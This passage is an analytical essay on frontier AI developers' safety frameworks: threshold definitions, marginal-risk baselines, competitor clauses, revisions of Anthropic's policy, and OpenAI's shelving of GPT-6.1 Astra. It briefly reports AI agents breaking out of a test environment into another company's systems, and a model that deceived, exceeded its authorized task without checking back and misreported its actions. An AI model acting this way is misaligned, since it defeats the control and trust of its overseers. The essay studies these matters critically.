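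Reversing the burden of proof also does less than it seems to when the same company supplies and judges the evidence. The company can decide how hard to look for a dangerous ability and how much doubt it must have before it says it can't rule that ability out. The Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent decisions were easier because the safeguards were ready and both products could still go on sale. A better test would be a case where the developer could not rule out a danger, had no adequate safeguard and stood to lose months by waiting.

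### A threshold with a number in it

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is more specific than CB-2. A model reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, as long as automation plausibly explains much of the increase and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration.

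Doubling the rate of progress here means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold improvement. At double the rate, the combined improvement in a year would be 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic wrote that the model had not met this threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's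 research is going.

Both can be true because the policy covers what Anthropic expects as well as what it observes. But someone who read only "has not met the threshold" in the system card would have had a very incomplete picture of the company's view. The distinction could also affect whether an external review is required. Anthropic promises a full one when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed this threshold and the report omits information important to judging the risk. If only the company's trajectory has crossed it, the wording does not clearly require that review.

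Outside evidence made the judgement easier to challenge. Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.2, citing a METR estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate may not measure exactly what Anthropic means by progress, but it is close enough to 2 to call the decision into question. He could not make a comparable objection about biology because Anthropic had not said what score would count as reaching CB-2.

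METR had also tested an early version of Mythos 5.2. In observations dated 23 September, METR (2026) thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain about this. METR was not paid for this work, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. The test covered only AI research, so it did not check Anthropic's judgement about biology.

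### How much the frameworks promise

Clearer thresholds would not help much if the promises attached to them were weak. In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues published an assessment of twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 percent. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. These scores depend on which criteria the assessors chose and how they weighted them, but the low combined score suggests that the whole industry shares some gaps, which a developer cannot fill by copying its rivals.

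A common weakness of AI safety frameworks is that they do not specify how strong their promises are. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, says that the sections on safeguards mostly do not state how confident OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A developer could apply the required kind of safeguard, such as a filter on dangerous questions, and claim to have kept its promise even if users could bypass the filter fairly easily.

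OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the same revision as strengthening the requirements to "sufficiently minimize" risk. Both descriptions could be right, since a requirement can be stronger than the old one and still leave open how much evidence is enough. "Sufficiently" has the same weakness as NASA's "acceptable", because neither word specifies a standard.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, make the more basic argument that safety frameworks imply unreasonable confidence. Listing thresholds in advance, they argue, suggests that developers know which abilities are dangerous and will recognize them in time. The biology test on Mythos 5.2 gives this argument some support. It measured what particular people achieved with the model in 16 hours, using tools that sometimes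 got in their way, so it could not establish the most that anyone could achieve with it.

Anthropic is fairly open about such limits in its longer documents, but it still has to place each model above or below a threshold before readers can know which safeguards to expect. Reporting a range of probabilities instead would require a confidence in the numbers that the tests do not support either.

The case for thresholds is that they let outsiders predict what a developer will do and check whether it did so. Without them, a company could decide anew for each model how much risk to tolerate. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes safety frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. GovAI also finds Anthropic's Risk Reports valuable but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

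The CB-2 threshold has predictable consequences, but it is hard to check how Anthropic applies it. Fixed pass marks would solve that problem but could create another. When Anthropic stopped using prespecified evaluations in 2024, it argued that such tests might miss new dangers or raise alarms well below the real threshold, and that its best tests changed too often to fix in advance. That is a good reason not to let a single score decide, but Anthropic could still announce beforehand that if a model got a certain result, such as a feasibility score of 5, it would have to explain in detail why the model remained below CB-2.

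## How AI developers change what counts as acceptable risk

Announcing a result in advance helps only if the developer doesn't change it later. A developer can change it openly by rewriting its framework, or it can keep the wording and change what it compares its models with, which outsiders are less likely to notice.

Developers often make this comparison in terms of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline, rather than absolute risk, the total. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list several possible baselines in their GovAI brief, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, including human performance, the models available in 2023, the developer's own previous model and a competitor's model. They consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, partly because it is easier to estimate than absolute risk. It also fits common sense, since a model that only repeats a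 chemistry textbook does not make anyone more dangerous.

The measure becomes misleading when the baseline moves. Suppose that today's AI models together create a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, and that every developer considers a release acceptable if it adds no more than 0.2 percentage points. One company's release raises the total to 1.2 percent. A second company includes that model in its baseline, adds another 0.2 points and also stays within the limit. After ten such releases the total is 3 percent, although every developer truthfully reported a small increase. If they had all measured from the original 1 percent, the second release would have exceeded the limit.

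A fixed baseline is also a problem, because the second company would have to stop over risk that the first created. But with a moving baseline, no company is accountable for the total risk.

### Competitors' models as the baseline

By October 2025, thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Such comparisons are unusual in other industries. As the brief points out, an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

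OpenAI's provision, added in April 2025, applies if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" the situation and judges that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and share information to support that claim. OpenAI argues that the competitor's model would already have raised the risk and limited what OpenAI's safeguards could achieve. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the provision as soon as it appeared.

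Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework says the company may adjust security levels if a model lacks "capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models" that have weaker security. The company's reason is that stronger security would then bring little benefit.

Anthropic's provision has become broader over time. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024 Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to keep its models' absolute risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that promise held whatever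 other developers did, but the 2024 provision allowed an exception.

Anthropic gives a serious reason for the change. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

The current policy lets Anthropic justify going ahead partly by pointing to "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". But every other company can describe Anthropic's models as unavoidable in the same way. When Anthropic uses this argument, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve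 the Risk Report. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who interprets the policy, is also one of the two people whose approval is enough when the argument does not play a major role.

Anthropic also promises to say when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. In the invented example, it would report the 3 percent as well as the 0.2 percent.

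Comparison with competitors can also raise standards. Anthropic says it will delay a highly capable model if necessary to match competitors who have all made a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk. That promise applies only when Anthropic has "strong evidence" about those competitors, and it expects that it will often lack such evidence. By contrast, to argue that its marginal risk is low, it only has to report what it knows about them.

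Williams and colleagues doubt that developers can know enough about competitors' models and safeguards. Anthropic had trouble establishing what its own Opus 4 could do, and companies keep some safeguards secret. Even with perfect information, matching a competitor's weaker safeguards leaves total risk unchanged only under conditions that often don't hold. For example, a would-be attacker may not know about the competitor's model, or may find it hard to run. Two models with different strengths may be more useful together than either alone. Harm from bad health advice grows with the number of people using poorly protected models. If one model has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, adding a second like it could double the total chance of an escape.

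### One threshold through five revisions

Anthropic publishes a log of changes to its policy, so outsiders can follow how a threshold changes from version to version. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for automated AI research. That threshold has changed as follows.

| Date | Change | Reason given | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development | AI might improve faster than Anthropic could evaluate it | Tighter |
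| March 2025 | It split the threshold in two: automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically speeding up AI progress | To clarify which abilities need stronger safeguards | Mostly clarification |
| February 2026 | It rewrote the whole policy and made its strictest safeguards recommendations for the industry | One developer cannot keep the overall risk low alone | Looser |
| April 2026 | It specified that AI progress must double, not researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording ambiguous | Looser than the other reading |
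| July 2026 | It specified that steady or slowing progress does not count, even if progress would be far slower without AI | A steady trend may simply continue and not accelerate | Looser |

In the log, Anthropic cites no test result or incident as the reason for any of these changes. It describes the April revision as mostly clarification, but acknowledges that the new definition involved "some substantive changes" to match what it had meant.

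The timing of the February rewrite looks bad. Anthropic (2026) announced on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of the two thresholds, but that ruling out that it had was becoming harder and more subjective than the company would like. Two weeks later the company replaced the policy, and the current version has no threshold for automating entry-level research.

Still, the change may have made little practical difference. Crossing the lower threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain the dangers of a model pursuing its own goals and how it had reduced them. But Anthropic had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Even with the narrower July wording, the company told investors that it had met the remaining threshold.

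One smaller change is harder to defend by its results. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval between tests to six months. It explained that rushed tests are worse, which is plausible, and a three-day delay hardly matters. But relaxing a rule after breaking it is how departures from a standard become normal.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard by excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered. It reasoned that a weapons disaster was more likely to come from many users getting around the safeguards than from an employee stealing the model. That may be right, but Anthropic made the change in the same month that it first released a model under ASL-3 and had to meet the standard.

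### Telling learning from drift

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply Vaughan's idea to AI companies. They argue that companies can complete every safety procedure and still drift towards disaster, because the drift happens through those procedures.

The paper names four mechanisms. Three appear in Vaughan's account of NASA: production pressure, false assurance from past success, and structural secrecy, which at AI companies keeps information from passing between safety staff and the people who decide on releases. The fourth is that independent oversight erodes, or in AI barely develops, because companies write and enforce the rules meant to limit them.

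Most of the evidence comes from older accidents: Challenger, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. Finding that out would require studying organizations that faced the same pressures and had no accident.

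The evidence about AI companies is more limited, and includes the public resignations of safety researchers and the companies' control over their own rules. The paper concedes that this evidence fits organizations that are learning as well as ones that are drifting. It also notes that AI companies are much more aware of these dangers than NASA was, and that an AI model's failures are harder to define than the erosion of an O-ring, which engineers could measure. The paper goes too far in claiming that people arguing for caution at AI companies now bear the burden of proof, as they did at NASA. Anthropic and OpenAI both applied stronger safeguards in 2025 without proof of danger.

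"The Opacity of Risk" is most useful for its test of whether a company is learning or drifting. A learning company's revisions should follow new safety information, while a drifting company's should follow competitive events, with more permissive language and more entrenched provisions about competitors. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite fits drift fairly well because the company itself gave competition as the reason, although it was preparing for a problem that had not yet occurred. Google DeepMind is a partial counterexample. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it removed that line seven months later.

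Many of the changes in Anthropic's log fit neither description, because Anthropic made them after having trouble applying the rule. Such trouble can be a good reason to rewrite a rule, but it also tends to appear just as a model gets close to the threshold. A second check is to apply the old wording to the new model. If the old rule would have required a safeguard that the new one doesn't, the developer should be able to point to something it has learned about the danger, not just to the difficulty of applying the old rule.

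By this check, the April and July revisions matter only if a model could have met the broader wording but not the narrower one. Anthropic could settle this by reporting its judgement under both wordings for the first few models after each revision.

### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's changes in the summer of 2026 are a clearer case of learning. In July, agents it was evaluating broke out of their test environment and into another company's live systems. Barkett and colleagues cite this as a sign that the danger is no longer hypothetical. In early August, OpenAI found that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra.

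OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both events as reasons for stricter rules. The company paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It began requiring stronger evidence throughout training that models behave as intended. It also expanded its automated monitoring, which used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models being monitored.

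On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explains that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back with them. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026), the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one for staying within its authorized task and one for reporting what it had done.

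Unlike Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, this is close to a hard case, because OpenAI gave up a planned release of a model it had advertised as state of the art. It also shows that a relative baseline can favour caution. A developer that won't release a model more deceptive than its last one at least keeps deception from getting worse. But the last model may itself be dangerous, as NASA's usual level of foam loss was.

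But neither account of the decision gives a score that the model had to reach. If a later model passes, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it behaved better or OpenAI lowered the threshold. On the day it confirmed the decision, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing the most advanced training runs. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so they are a goal rather than a current standard.

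In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit but objects that a private company should not be making such a decision. The objection holds even if OpenAI chose correctly, because nothing in the episode would have prevented it from choosing differently.

### Public frameworks and private meetings

Outsiders learned mainly from the inquiry after the accident how NASA had relabelled foam strikes. With AI developers' frameworks, they can compare published versions and complain about a looser word within days, as readers did before Anthropic's April revision. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework, so they can't withdraw an embarrassing one without replacing it.

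The law has also led developers to write more documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under the California law, alongside the Preparedness Framework. In its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense, and it deals with legal definitions elsewhere. A company may therefore use the same term in two senses, much as two NASA offices once closed the same foam problem under incompatible labels. It may also be able to loosen its voluntary promises without changing the document that the law requires.

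A published framework also does not show how a company applies it. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, warn that organizations can carry out risk management as an end in itself, detached from reducing risk. To detect this, outsiders would need to know what people say when deciding on a release, and outsiders rarely have that information.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that the company's Safety Advisory Group considers whether a model is "safe enough to deploy". The public normally sees the published findings, but not the group's doubts or how it worded them when it passed them on. The Columbia investigators, by contrast, knew what people had said in the meeting, so they could show that Linda Ham had dropped the word "yet".

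Anthropic has opened its process somewhat further. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and since July Anthropic has had to disclose when it removes material from the public version. But the July revision also dropped the requirement that Anthropic share the full report with all staff who have regular clearance. Roughly once a year, an outside firm will check whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions about risk were sound.

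A few months after each release, developers could publish the written advice behind it, with details that would help an attacker removed. Readers could then compare the advice with the system card and see which doubts are missing from the card.
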